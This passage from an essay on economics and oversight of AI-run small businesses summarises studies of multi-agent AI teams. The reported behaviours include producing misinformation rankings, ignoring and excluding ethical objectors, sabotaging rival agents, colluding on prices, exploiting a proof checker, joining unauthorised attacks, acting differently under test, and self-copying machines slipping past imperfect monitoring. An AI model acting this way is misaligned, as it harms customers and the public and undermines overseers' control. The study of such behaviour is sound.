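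0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence,

with the highest first. If both quantities run from 0 to 1, an article that is certainly false scores 1, and one that is certainly true scores 0.3. The organization's list was 88% misinformation and drew 4.1 million views. The single agent's list was 20% misinformation, which also broke the limit, and drew 2.7 million. Even the organization's documentation had relaxed the target from 5% to 20%, a small case of control loss.

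This failure may have been a mix-up. The organization's formula would make sense for choosing which articles human fact-checkers should review first, so one agent may have built a detector that another mistook for a recommender. Shen and colleagues accept that a lack of ability can cause bad conduct. A founder who found such a fault would need better tests of how the agents' work fits together, and new instructions about honesty probably wouldn't help.

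The other mechanism is that agents that notice a problem don't change the outcome. In the consulting organizations, some agents sent emails about ethical concerns. Colleagues busy with their own tasks ignored these emails, then left the objectors off later emails. Other agents added a caveat to an unethical plan instead of rejecting it. The coding agents tended to defer. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests and approved the work.

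The booking business could lose a rule in both ways at once. Suppose the founder's brief is to get more renewals without tricking clinics. The coordinating agent tells one worker to redesign the account page and another to reduce cancellations, but doesn't tell either about the ban on tricks. The support worker notices that clinics can't find the cancellation button and reports it, but the worker redesigning the page hasn't been told to read such reports.

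The evidence for these mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the gap. It comes from reading transcripts, and Shen and colleagues report no experiment that removed one mechanism to see how much of the gap remained. They say that simple forms of review don't close the gap, but they give no figures.

### How much depends on the model

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The table shows how far organizations scored above (+) or below (−) single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

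| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis care | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In consulting and sepsis care, the ethics gap nearly disappeared, but so did the business advantage, which was the reason to use an organization. In news recommendation, both gaps stayed about the same size, but the newer model raised the ethics scores of single agents and organizations equally, and an organization running Opus 4.5 scored about 0.07 higher on ethics than a single agent running Opus 4.1. The averages don't show some rare failures. On the car plant and election campaign tasks, organizations running Opus 4.5 still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores.

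Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organization. Organizations running GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly, so that comparison measures competence more than conduct. The researchers also graded OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own published specification and again found differences on only some tasks, including lending.

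The organization's structure affected the scores much less than the model did. Shen and colleagues randomly generated 90 consulting organizations of 3 to 16 agents and found that scores differed only slightly between hierarchies, hubs and flat structures. A founder is therefore unlikely to fix bad conduct by changing who reports to whom.

These results apply only indirectly to a business that includes its founder, because no human took part in these organizations after setting the task. If single agents behave better because they see the whole problem, a founder who also sees it might restore a missing rule. But a founder who reads only the finished proposal knows little more than the client does, and one who praises every rise in renewals may make the group's conduct worse. The tasks also set profit against ethics by design, so the gap of 2.92 points isn't an estimate of how groups behave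 in routine work such as answering clinics' emails.

### Later experiments on the conduct of teams

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests more cleanly whether a group uses important information that only one member has. Four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, and each fact that favours the right one is known to only one agent. An agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups running the other Claude models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. If only one worker knows why a plan would harm clinics, it is in much the same position as an agent with one of these unshared facts.

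In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though some agents locked the others out first. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Some of the agents that made peace asked for a human to step in, but in several runs Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the three versions, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. A founder who gave two workers conflicting orders might therefore see a calm, cooperative group that had settled the conflict without asking.

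Some bad behaviour appears only when businesses interact. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. If the booking business and its rivals all let AI agents set prices, testing the founder's agents in isolation would not reveal this kind of price coordination.

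Dissent sometimes succeeds. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on mathematical proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating, but one found a weakness in the automatic checker, and others copied its method. Some agents, however, examined suspicious proofs, warned the rest, filed complaints and proposed fixes. DeepMind's agents had a public board and a feedback system, whereas Shen and colleagues' consultants could email only the agents on their contact lists. That may explain why the complaints were more visible in the DeepMind study, although the models and tasks also differed.

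Agents may also object to a plan and then take part in it. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that when OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, some said this was outside their brief but joined in anyway, while a few refused. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "We should obey collective".

Anthropic's November 2026 report *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which the agents had much less room to misbehave. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, without a researcher directing them. They had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all their actions. The time taken and the length of the proof, one seventh that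 of the earlier version, measure the team's output.

That team also divided its work far more finely than any small business would. According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the agents split the hardest part into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. Control loss could be large over ten levels. The proof checker catches it in that project, but no automatic check would detect that a rule against misleading clinics had been lost between levels.

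Results from older models may not apply to newer ones. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to achieve goals together. Such training could make agents better at passing on a concern, or more inclined to go along with the group. All these experiments used groups of only AI agents, so the founder of the booking business would have to find out separately what difference a human makes.

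### A test for the booking business

The founder can adapt Shen and colleagues' design by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to the group, while also varying the founder's own part. A friend writes 60 small tasks, such as reducing cancellations or collecting late payments, in which the business could gain by treating clinics badly. Each brief states the rules once, including a ban on hiding the cancellation page. The clinics are simulated, so no customer is harmed. The single agent and the group have the same models, tools and total computing budget.

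The founder's part takes three forms:

1. The founder does nothing after handing over the brief. This resembles the arrangement in Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, in which people set the strategy and Claude carries it out.
2. The founder spends ten minutes checking the finished work and can send it back.
3. The founder spends ten minutes checking the plan before work starts. For the group, this means reading what the coordinating agent has told each worker to do.

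Without the founder, both the single agent and the group can attempt all 60 tasks. If one breaks a rule in 10% of runs and the other in 30%, this gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The founder should see each task only once, because they would remember a trick. They can check either the plan or the finished work, from either the single agent or the group, which makes four combinations. Dividing the 60 tasks among these at random gives 15 tasks each and takes the founder ten hours. Fifteen tasks per combination can reveal only a large difference, such as 20% against 70%.

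The friend should score results and conduct separately. In a task about cancellations, the result is how many fewer simulated clinics cancel. To score conduct, two people should list the rules the work breaks, without knowing who did it or whether the founder checked it. They should use the finished product rather than read its description, because in the news example the documentation gave the opposite impression from the code. They should also count refusals separately and look at the worst case as well as the average.

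The following results are invented, and for simplicity they treat every task as one about cancellations.

| Founder's part | One agent: fall in cancellations | One agent: runs that break a rule | Group: fall in cancellations | Group: runs that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after the brief | 20% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Checks the finished work | 19% | 7% | 29% | 67% |
| Checks the plan | 20% | 7% | 27% | 13% |

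Given these figures, the founder should use the group and check its plans. Checking the plans eliminates most of the rule violations, and the group still prevents more cancellations than the single agent. Checking the finished work hardly helps, perhaps because a hidden button is easy to miss among dozens of changes to a page. If checking the plans had not helped either, the founder would have had reason to go back to a single agent for work that could harm clinics.

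Two more versions of the test would show how the group stops following its rules, and they need almost none of the founder's time. In one, a program copies all the rules into every worker's instructions. If the group then behaves as well as the single agent, the coordinating agent was dropping rules when it divided the work. In the other, the friend secretly tells one worker to object whenever a plan would mislead clinics, then checks whether the plan changes and whether the other workers keep writing to the objector. If they stop, the founder could have objections sent straight to their own inbox, though a worker that objects to everything would soon use up the founder's attention.

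A good score in the simulation doesn't prove good conduct, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The founder can have the same two people rate a random sample of real decisions to see whether the business breaks rules more often with actual clinics than in the simulation. The founder should also repeat the AI-only parts of the test whenever a vendor replaces a model.

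## Choosing the unit in economic models

Suppose an AI vendor wants to know how much less computing the booking business will buy if the price doubles. An economist modeling this has to choose the unit of analysis, which is the entity that makes the decision. It could be the founder, the whole business, or each worker that places orders. Economists usually choose a person or a firm, and many of their results depend on properties of people that hybrid groups may lack.

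### Five assumptions about individuals

The first welfare theorem states that if everything people care about has a price, and nobody is big enough to influence prices, then the market outcome is efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The second states that, under further conditions, markets can reach any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes wealth. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) points out that the first theorem also assumes that the number of agents is fixed, that their preferences come from outside the model, and that whoever makes a choice is the one whose welfare counts.

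| Assumption | A result that uses it | How the booking business breaks it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stable preference ordering | Demand theory, which predicts purchases from prices and income | Different workers control the budget at different times | Model several members whose influence can shift |
| Labour limited by one person's hours | An hour of rest costs an hour's pay | The AI agents work while the founder rests | Treat AI work as a purchased input, and the founder's hours as a separate limit |
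| A fixed number of agents | Both welfare theorems | The coordinating agent copies a worker for an hour, then deletes it | Count only people, or let the model predict the number of copies |
| Preferences set outside the model | Efficient markets give people what they want | The founder chooses the workers' goals, and their reports influence the founder's | Add a stage in which somebody chooses or changes the goals |
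| Households separate from firms | Owners want the highest profit, whatever their tastes | The founder's evenings are an input to the business | Model a household that also produces |

The limit on hours is the easiest to fix. In the household models that Chiappori and Mazzocco survey in *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions* (2017), each member divides a fixed amount of time between paid work, household production and leisure. The founder's AI agents keep working during an hour off, so the hour costs only what the business loses when something goes wrong or waits for a decision. That might be $20 on a quiet Sunday and $50,000 on the day a hospital group wants an answer. If the founder works 2,000 hours a year and the business adds $600,000 of value, the average of $300 an hour doesn't measure this cost.

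*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) treats AI as an ordinary input. Its equation for the sector that produces AI is

Y = A·(L + X)^α·C^(1−α),

where Y is output, A is productivity, L is labour that AI can replace, X is AI, and C is labour that AI can't replace. One can use the same equation for the booking business, with L at zero and the founder's hours as C. If α is 0.5, four times as much AI work only doubles output unless the founder works more too.

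Choosing a unit is harder when the number of agents can change. If a vendor offered ten free hours of computing to every AI agent that asked, the founder could get more hours by copying agents. Perrier (2026) notes in *Post-AGI Economies* that comparing welfare before and after agents copy, merge or split requires a rule about what counts as the same agent. Counting only people is the easiest rule, and it works as long as the AI agents' own welfare doesn't matter. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) instead treats population size as an outcome of its model, in which AI behaviour affects human growth and human responses affect how fast AI reproduces.

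Models also need to treat preferences differently when someone can choose them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, observes that people often gain by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. Such a person may be hard to find, but an owner could give an AI agent the right preferences. Suppose a contract between the booking business and a hospital group would create $10,000 of gains to share. If only the founder's AI agent refuses anything below $7,000, the hospital group does best to accept $3,000. If both sides give their agents the same instruction, there is no deal and they lose the $10,000. The survey suggests modelling this as a two-stage game in which people choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain.

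The model needs to include the founder's home life only if the founder can't buy an equally good substitute for their own work. Suppose somebody equally good would take late calls for $50 an hour. The business should then accept late calls whenever they earn more than that, and the founder's taste for free evenings only determines who answers. If nobody else can take the calls, the founder's tastes determine whether the business accepts them, and profit alone no longer predicts what the business does.

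### How economists already handle groups

The profit-maximising firm is the group that economists most often treat as one agent. Its owners may want different things, but a higher profit lets each of them buy more of what they want, so they can all agree to maximise profit as long as the firm can't influence prices. The basic model leaves out employees' own aims and assumes that the firm does whatever is most profitable for its owners.

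Consumers are harder to combine. W. M. Gorman worked out in the 1950s when a group of them buys like one person who has their total income. Each member i must have a demand of the form

xᵢ = Aᵢ(p) + B(p)·mᵢ,

where p stands for prices and mᵢ for that member's income. The members can differ in Aᵢ but must share B, so they all spend an extra dollar in the same way. Suppose the booking business gives its workers separate budgets, and the support worker would put 70 cents of each extra dollar into computing, while the sales worker would put in 20 cents. Moving $1,000 from support to sales then cuts spending on computing by $500, although the total budget hasn't changed.

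Without such a condition, the rationality of the members guarantees very little about the group. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, from the 1970s, shows that when rational consumers trade what they own, their total demand can take practically any shape. It only has to be continuous, stay the same when all prices double, and keep the value of what people want to buy equal to the value of what they want to sell. If the AI workers traded computing time among themselves, each could pass every test of rationality while their combined demand looked nothing like that of a rational buyer. However, the theorem allows for any preferences, and a founder who has read the workers' instructions can rule many of them out.

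Economists have studied households to test whether a small group acts as a single agent. If a household has a single utility function, only its total income affects what it buys, so it doesn't matter whether a cash payment goes to the wife or the husband. Economists call this income pooling, and Chiappori and Mazzocco report that tests generally reject it. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) found the same for couples in Canadian surveys of household spending. The couples also failed another standard test of demand theory, which people living alone passed. This suggests that the failure came from treating two people as one, rather than from a flaw in the theory of individual choice.

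Pierre-André Chiappori's alternative, the collective model, gives each member a utility function and assumes only that they reach an efficient result. For two members, A and B, the household chooses purchases x to maximise

μ·u_A(x) + (1 − μ)·u_B(x)

within its budget. This resembles the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem, except that the weight μ can change with prices, income or outside circumstances such as divorce law. Browning and Chiappori could not reject this model for the Canadian couples.

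Some bargaining groups still behave as one unit. Suppose the founder and the contractor must choose between two plans. Plan A is worth $900 to the founder and $100 to the contractor, while plan B is worth $500 and $600. If the contractor offers to cut the fee by $450 in return for plan B, the founder gets $950 and the contractor $150, so both do better than under plan A. Even a founder who could decide alone would then choose plan B. Power affects only the size of the payment. Economists call this ability to shift value between members transferable utility. The AI workers probably can't make such deals, because they have nothing of their own to pay each other with.

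Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem" describes another way for a group to act as one. Selfish children choose what to do, and a parent who cares about all of them then divides the family's income. Becker argued that the children will maximise that income because each gets a share of it. Chiappori and Mazzocco explain that the result requires much stronger conditions than Becker thought, and fails if the children also value their own free time. AI workers don't need free time, but an AI sales worker that cares about its own sign-up count could make the theorem fail in the same way, even if the founder divides computing time fairly.

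Members may also fail to cooperate at all. If each worker has to use its own computing allowance to update the shared notes, each will update them too rarely, because the others get most of the benefit. The collective model assumes that this kind of waste does not occur.

### Two purchases that no single buyer would make

A business with one bank account can also fail to act as one buyer. Suppose the booking business spends $5,000 a week on advertising and computing. Prices and costs in the table are in thousands of dollars.

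| | Prices (advertising, computing) | Units bought (advertising, computing) | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 |
| Week 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 |

In week 1, the business could have bought week 2's combination and had $1,000 left. A single buyer who likes having more would turn that down only if it preferred (1, 2) to (2, 1). In week 2, the business made the opposite choice, which implies that it preferred (2, 1) to (1, 2). No stable preference ordering fits both choices.

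One might object that a business wants profit, and that these rules are for consumers. But suppose each combination brings in the same revenue in either week. If R is revenue, a business that maximises profit chooses (1, 2) in week 1 only if

R(1, 2) − 5 ≥ R(2, 1) − 4,

so (1, 2) must bring in at least $1,000 more than (2, 1). By the same reasoning, week 2 requires (2, 1) to bring in at least $1,000 more than (1, 2). The purchases therefore rule out a profit-maximising firm as well.

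Shifting control between two workers explains them easily. Suppose the sales worker's utility is the logarithm of the amount of advertising, a, and the engineering worker's is the logarithm of the amount of computing, c. The business maximises

μ·log(a) + (1 − μ)·log(c),

which means that it spends a share μ of its budget on advertising. It spent 1 of 5 on advertising in week 1 and 4 of 5 in week 2, so the sales worker's weight rose from 0.2 to 0.8. This could happen if the coordinating agent gives more say to whichever worker complains most, and workers complain when the things they need get expensive.

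An outsider could exploit this. Computing cost twice as much in week 1 as in week 2, yet the business bought twice as much, so the vendor received $4,000 instead of $1,000. A vendor that noticed the pattern would have good reason to raise its price.

The founder may instead have decided between the two weeks that advertising mattered more. To check, the founder can wait until week 1's prices return. If the weights depend on prices, the business will again buy one unit of advertising and two of computing. If its preferences have changed and it now always spends 80% on advertising, it will buy four units of advertising and half a unit of computing.

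The shifting-control explanation is also weak, because it would fit any two purchases. Every way of dividing the budget between two goods corresponds to some value of μ. *The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) shows that this problem is general, because its conditions on demand rule nothing out when a group has at least as many members as there are goods. These two weeks are therefore strong evidence against a single buyer but no evidence for two bargaining workers.

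### Counting the decision-makers

The collective model becomes testable when the data cover more kinds of purchase. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) presents a revealed-preference test for groups that requires only prices and the group's total purchases, so an observer need not know which member used what.

Browning and colleagues describe another test, based on changes that affect members' influence but not prices, the budget or anyone's preferences. When two members share control, every such change acts only through the weight μ, so if one change affects advertising twice as much as another does, it must also affect everything else twice as much.

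In the booking business, the founder could change which report the coordinating agent reads first. Separately, the founder could change whether the sales worker sends a midweek summary that repeats the notes. The figures below are invented.

| Change | Advertising | Computing | Design work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent reads the sales report first | +$200 | −$120 | −$80 |
| Sales worker sends a summary: what two decision-makers would imply | +$100 | −$60 | −$40 |
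| Sales worker sends a summary: what the business does | +$100 | −$10 | −$90 |

The last two rows don't match, so one weight is not enough. Either at least three components influence the budget, or the business is missing changes that would suit everyone. Even if the rows had matched, there could still have been more than two decision-makers, because this comparison can't distinguish members whose influence has the same effect on purchases. Copies of a worker with identical instructions would be very hard to tell apart this way. A group that wastes opportunities can also produce matching rows, since Chiappori and Mazzocco mention a model of uncooperative spouses that predicts the same proportions.

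### When AI agents choose for people

The welfare theorems assume that people choose for themselves. Hadfield and Koh identify two separate losses when AI agents choose for them imperfectly. First, a person ends up with the wrong goods even if every price is right, as if they had made the mistake themselves. Second, mistaken orders move prices, so prices no longer reflect what people want. The second loss disappears if each buyer is small compared with the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

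Independence is very important here. Suppose 10,000 businesses let AI agents order computing, and a typical order is 20 units too high or too low. If the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is ρ, the typical error in the average order is

20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10,000).

If the mistakes are independent, this is 0.2 units, which hardly affects the price. If they have a correlation of only 0.25, it is about 10 units, and adding more businesses barely reduces it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* notes that AI instances of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all at once. Even if every price were right, each business would still lose from its own agent's mistakes.

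AI agents' mistakes can also help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which the agents' distorted choices lead sellers to cut prices, and consumers gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes.

Perrier shows that if an AI agent chooses for a person, and its valuation of every affordable option is within d of the person's own, the person loses at most 2d. Suppose the founder values one advertising plan at $10,000 and another at $9,200, and the coordinating agent may misvalue either plan by up to $500. It could value the first at $9,500 and the second at $9,700, so it would choose the second. The founder would lose $800, within the limit of $1,000. To use this result, the founder has to know the agent's largest error over all affordable options, which is difficult when the agent can invent plans the founder has never seen.

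Perrier also restates the first welfare theorem for an economy with AI agents. Markets are still efficient if, among other conditions, nobody manipulates anyone else's preferences without compensation or regulation, and a charge for divergence leads each AI agent to choose as its principal would have. But that last condition assumes the delegation problem has been solved, so the theorem is more useful as a list of things to check than as a reason to expect efficient markets.

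The second welfare theorem needs a stable account of each agent's welfare, because a government that redistributes wealth has to know what would make each agent better off. In the second paper, Perrier considers AI systems whose choices fit different preference orderings in different contexts, but no single ordering overall. The booking business's two purchases are a small example. One could add a rule such as "the engineering worker decides when computing is expensive", but Perrier warns that such a rule doesn't settle what is good for the agent if somebody else can manipulate the context.

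### Machines that copy themselves

A more extreme failure occurs in a model by Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Firms use machines and electricity to make consumer goods and new machines. An ordinary firm chooses how much electricity to use, e, and how many machines to make, h, to maximise

f(e) − h + p·h − p − w·e,

where f(e) is total output, p is the price of a machine, w is the price of electricity, and consumer goods cost 1. Ely and Szentes then move one decision. The firm still chooses e, but software in the machine fixes h, and every new machine gets a copy of that software. An efficient machine makes exactly one replacement for itself and puts the rest of its output into consumer goods.

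If buyers can read a machine's software, the price of a machine that makes too many copies of itself can fall to zero. Firms then give such machines less electricity, so they can't spread. If buyers can't tell machines apart, a machine that makes too many copies gets as much electricity as any other and multiplies faster. The only stable outcome is then one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

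Ely and Szentes prove that good but imperfect monitoring leads to the same outcome. Suppose buyers see how many machines each machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and scrap the copies whenever the reading is higher than an efficient machine could produce. The probability of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. A machine that makes 1.05 copies then has them scrapped 12.5% of the time, so its line shrinks, because 1.05 × 0.875 is about 0.92. A machine that makes 1.01 copies has them scrapped only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, per generation and doubles in about 140 generations. More precise monitoring reduces the amount of excess copying that can spread but does not eliminate it.

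The distribution of errors matters more than this result suggests. Ely and Szentes assume that errors become smoothly less likely towards the edge of their range, where the probability reaches zero. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would give itself away 5% of the time, and its line would shrink by about 4% per generation. People in the model also can't rewrite the software, and no government intervenes as consumption falls. The model gives good reason to doubt that prices alone will control self-copying AI, but it isn't a forecast.

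A habit could spread through the booking business in a similar way. Suppose the coordinating agent launches temporary helpers, each helper can launch more, and all of them inherit its notes. Notes that lead to slightly too many helpers would be copied more often than other notes. Unlike the firms in the model, the founder can delete those notes, but only after noticing the problem.

### Whether relabelling is enough

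For many questions, an economist can put "AI agent" where an existing model has "worker", "machine" or "firm". *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, for example, treats AI as an ordinary input that also helps to produce more AI. It predicts that growth continues while the wages of people AI can't replace rise without limit relative to the wages of people it can. Perrier accepts that badly aligned delegates, manipulation and unverifiable quality are familiar market failures, and argues only that AI makes them more common and larger in scale.

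Hadfield and Koh resist relabelling because other work questions whether language models' preferences are stable, small differences from human behaviour can have large effects once many agents interact, and nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising. They acknowledge its appeal, since experiments have found that the models often choose as if they were maximising expected utility. The September 2025 version of their survey also cites weak scores on economic reasoning, including a 2024 test in which GPT-4 Turbo did only 33% better than guessing. Those scores are too old to be strong evidence about current models. The doubt about stable preferences is more serious, because a model can be excellent at economics and still have preferences that change with context.

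In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, many ways of dividing AI between making more AI and making final goods lead to the same prices, wages and output. In Ely and Szentes's model, a slight shift towards making more machines eventually leaves people with nothing. The main difference is that owners control the split in the first model and software controls it in the second. Relabelling is therefore safe when the owner actually makes the decision that the old model assigns to them.

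The case for relabelling is stronger than Hadfield and Koh allow, because almost every fix for the five assumptions comes from existing economics. But the economist still has to choose the right model. If the vendor in the two-week example assumed that the business was a single buyer that always spends 80% of its budget on advertising, it would expect to sell half as much computing after doubling the price. If control of the business shifts, the vendor could instead sell twice as much as before.

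### A rule for choosing the unit

We can't use a model to answer a question about something it leaves out. Chiappori and Mazzocco point out that a model of the household as one decision-maker can hardly be used to predict how a new divorce law would affect each spouse, because it doesn't distinguish between them. The choice of unit should therefore depend first on the question, and then on what happens when money or influence moves within the group.

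| Model the group as | When | A question about the booking business |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | The question concerns its dealings with outsiders, and moving money or influence between components doesn't change what it does | Will it change payment provider if fees double? |
| Bargaining members | Moving money or influence changes what it does, at least two components have goals of their own, and they rarely miss a deal that would suit them all | How will it divide its budget between advertising and computing? |
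| A principal with agents | One party can set the others' tasks but can't see everything they know or do | How many refunds will break the founder's rules? |

To test whether the division of the budget affects what the business buys, the founder can move $1,000 from one worker's budget to another's in randomly chosen weeks, tell the workers they may spend it on anything the business needs, and compare total purchases in those weeks with purchases in other weeks. If purchases stay the same, the economist can treat the business as one unit when studying what it buys. If they change, the economist has to model the components.

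The principal-agent model suits most questions about the inside of the business, because the founder can rewrite any worker's instructions. A bargaining model is better for a business with two founders, or one whose founder leaves the workers to settle their own conflicts. If the workers regularly miss deals that would benefit them all, as with the neglected shared notes, the economist should model them as separate agents that don't cooperate. If two models still seem plausible, the economist can choose the one that predicts better, as with two possible boundaries.

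## Predicting firm size and competition

If one person with AI agents can do the work of a company, there may soon be many more small companies. But large companies can use the same agents and may take over the small ones' work instead. AI makes it cheaper both to run a firm and to buy from other firms, and economists disagree about which effect will be larger. Even a market with many small companies may have few real competitors if they all let the same AI model set their prices.

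### Why firms exist

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that although markets can coordinate production, firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. But running a firm also has costs, and as it grows, extra work becomes harder to organise and the owner makes more mistakes. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

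Most inventions affect both the cost of using markets and the cost of organising a firm. Coase noted in a footnote that the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut the first cost by more than the second. The same goes for AI. Suppose the booking business needs new advertisements every month, and they cost $450 whether its own AI worker or an outside specialist makes them.

| | Making them: computing and the founder's attention | Buying them: the fee, and finding and checking a supplier | Cheaper option |
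|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $250 + $200 = $450 | $300 + $150 = $450 | Neither |
| AI mostly helps with supervision | $250 + $80 = $330 | $300 + $100 = $400 | Making |
| AI mostly helps with buying | $250 + $150 = $400 | $300 + $30 = $330 | Buying |

AI lowers both costs in each case, but the business brings the work in-house in one and outsources it in the other.

Another theory explains firms by ownership. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes how Hart developed it with Sanford Grossman and later with John Moore. No contract covers everything that might happen, so someone must have the right to decide what to do in the cases it doesn't cover. Hart calls this the residual control right, and it belongs to the owner of the asset.

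In his example, a power company builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term coal contract that doesn't mention ash. Ten years later, the mine's owner can supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and demand a high price for anything better. A power company that foresees this may choose a worse site between several mines. It could also buy the mine, order cleaner coal and replace a manager who refuses to supply it. But if the mine's former owner stays on as manager, he has less reason to look for improvements, because the power company can take part of the gain.

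The two theories put the boundary of the booking business in different places. For Coase, a firm consists of whatever the owner directs, so the AI workers are inside it. Hart defines a firm by the assets it owns, which puts the models outside it because the vendors own them. If the contract doesn't say when a vendor may withdraw a model, the vendor decides, even if the founder has spent months adapting the workers to it. The founder can limit this risk by keeping a second vendor, much as the plant could build between several mines, or by running a model whose files anyone can download.

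AI also weakens the theory's main argument against large firms. A mine manager may stop coming up with ideas after a takeover because the new owner keeps the gains. An AI worker doesn't keep the gains from its ideas under any owner, so if a large company bought the booking business, only the founder and perhaps the contractor would have less reason to make an effort.

### Cheaper markets and smaller firms

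Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* (2025) that AI agents can reduce most of the costs of using markets: learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. An agent can collect many quotes at once and negotiate for months, because its only expense is computing. If nothing else changed, Coase's theory would predict that firms buy more from outside and become smaller.

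Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the line between what firms make and what they buy will shift, but they don't say in which direction. Their caution seems sensible, because cheap agents can also make markets worse. Employers already receive floods of AI-written job applications. If every designer's agent bid for every job, the founder's agent would have to sort through thousands of bids, and sellers might make their prices harder to compare.

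Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict smaller firms, but only in fields where knowledge changes quickly. They start from the cost of connecting suppliers' software. Without a common standard, every pair of suppliers may need its own connection, so twelve suppliers could need 66 connections, and a thirteenth could add twelve more. With a shared protocol, each supplier connects once, so a thirteenth adds only one connection. A small company can then build a product by combining the work of many narrow specialists.

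Specialists also spend less per client on keeping up with changes. If tracking the billing rules for clinics costs $60,000 a year, a specialist with 100 clients spends $600 on each. In fields where knowledge is stable, such as logistics and manufacturing, Klein and Wieczorek expect AI to favour large firms, because it reduces control loss in their hierarchies.

Somebody still has to check the work. In their model, the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers is

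b·k^γ + d·q·k²,

where b and d are constants and q is the fraction of the suppliers whose results have to agree with one another. The first part covers tests of each supplier's own work. It grows slowly if γ is below 1, which requires suppliers to share many of the same tests. The second part covers whether the results fit together, and going from two suppliers to six multiplies it by nine. Buying from many specialists therefore works for research or drafting, but probably not for settling payments, where every record has to match.

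Klein and Wieczorek make two testable predictions: adding a supplier should cost about the same regardless of how many there already are, and the coordination cost per task should stay roughly stable as suppliers multiply. Both could be true without firms getting any smaller, because a large company could connect a thousand of its own agents through the same protocol and could spread the $60,000 over 100 branches. So far, their evidence for both predictions is anecdotal, and they disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for businesses of this kind.

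### Data, copying and knowledge at the centre

Hadfield and Koh give reasons to expect larger firms. AI agents produce training data as they work, and the firm can use it to improve them and then copy the improvement to every agent it runs. Employees learn from experience too, but each new one has to be taught. Suppose a firm's cost per job falls by 10% each time it doubles the number of jobs it has done. A firm that has done 64 times as many jobs as its rival has doubled its total six more times, so its cost per job is 47% lower.

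The same skills may also be useful in several industries. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which, as it gradually becomes cheaper for one firm to keep many different capabilities, the economy suddenly shifts from specialised firms to a few large firms that operate in many industries. They add that large firms don't necessarily have the power to raise prices.

Whether large firms have an advantage depends largely on who keeps the data. If the booking business's vendor trains its models on the work of all its customers, a founder who starts tomorrow gets the same improvements as the largest software company, and the vendor gains the advantage of experience. If contracts keep each customer's data private, large customers benefit more.

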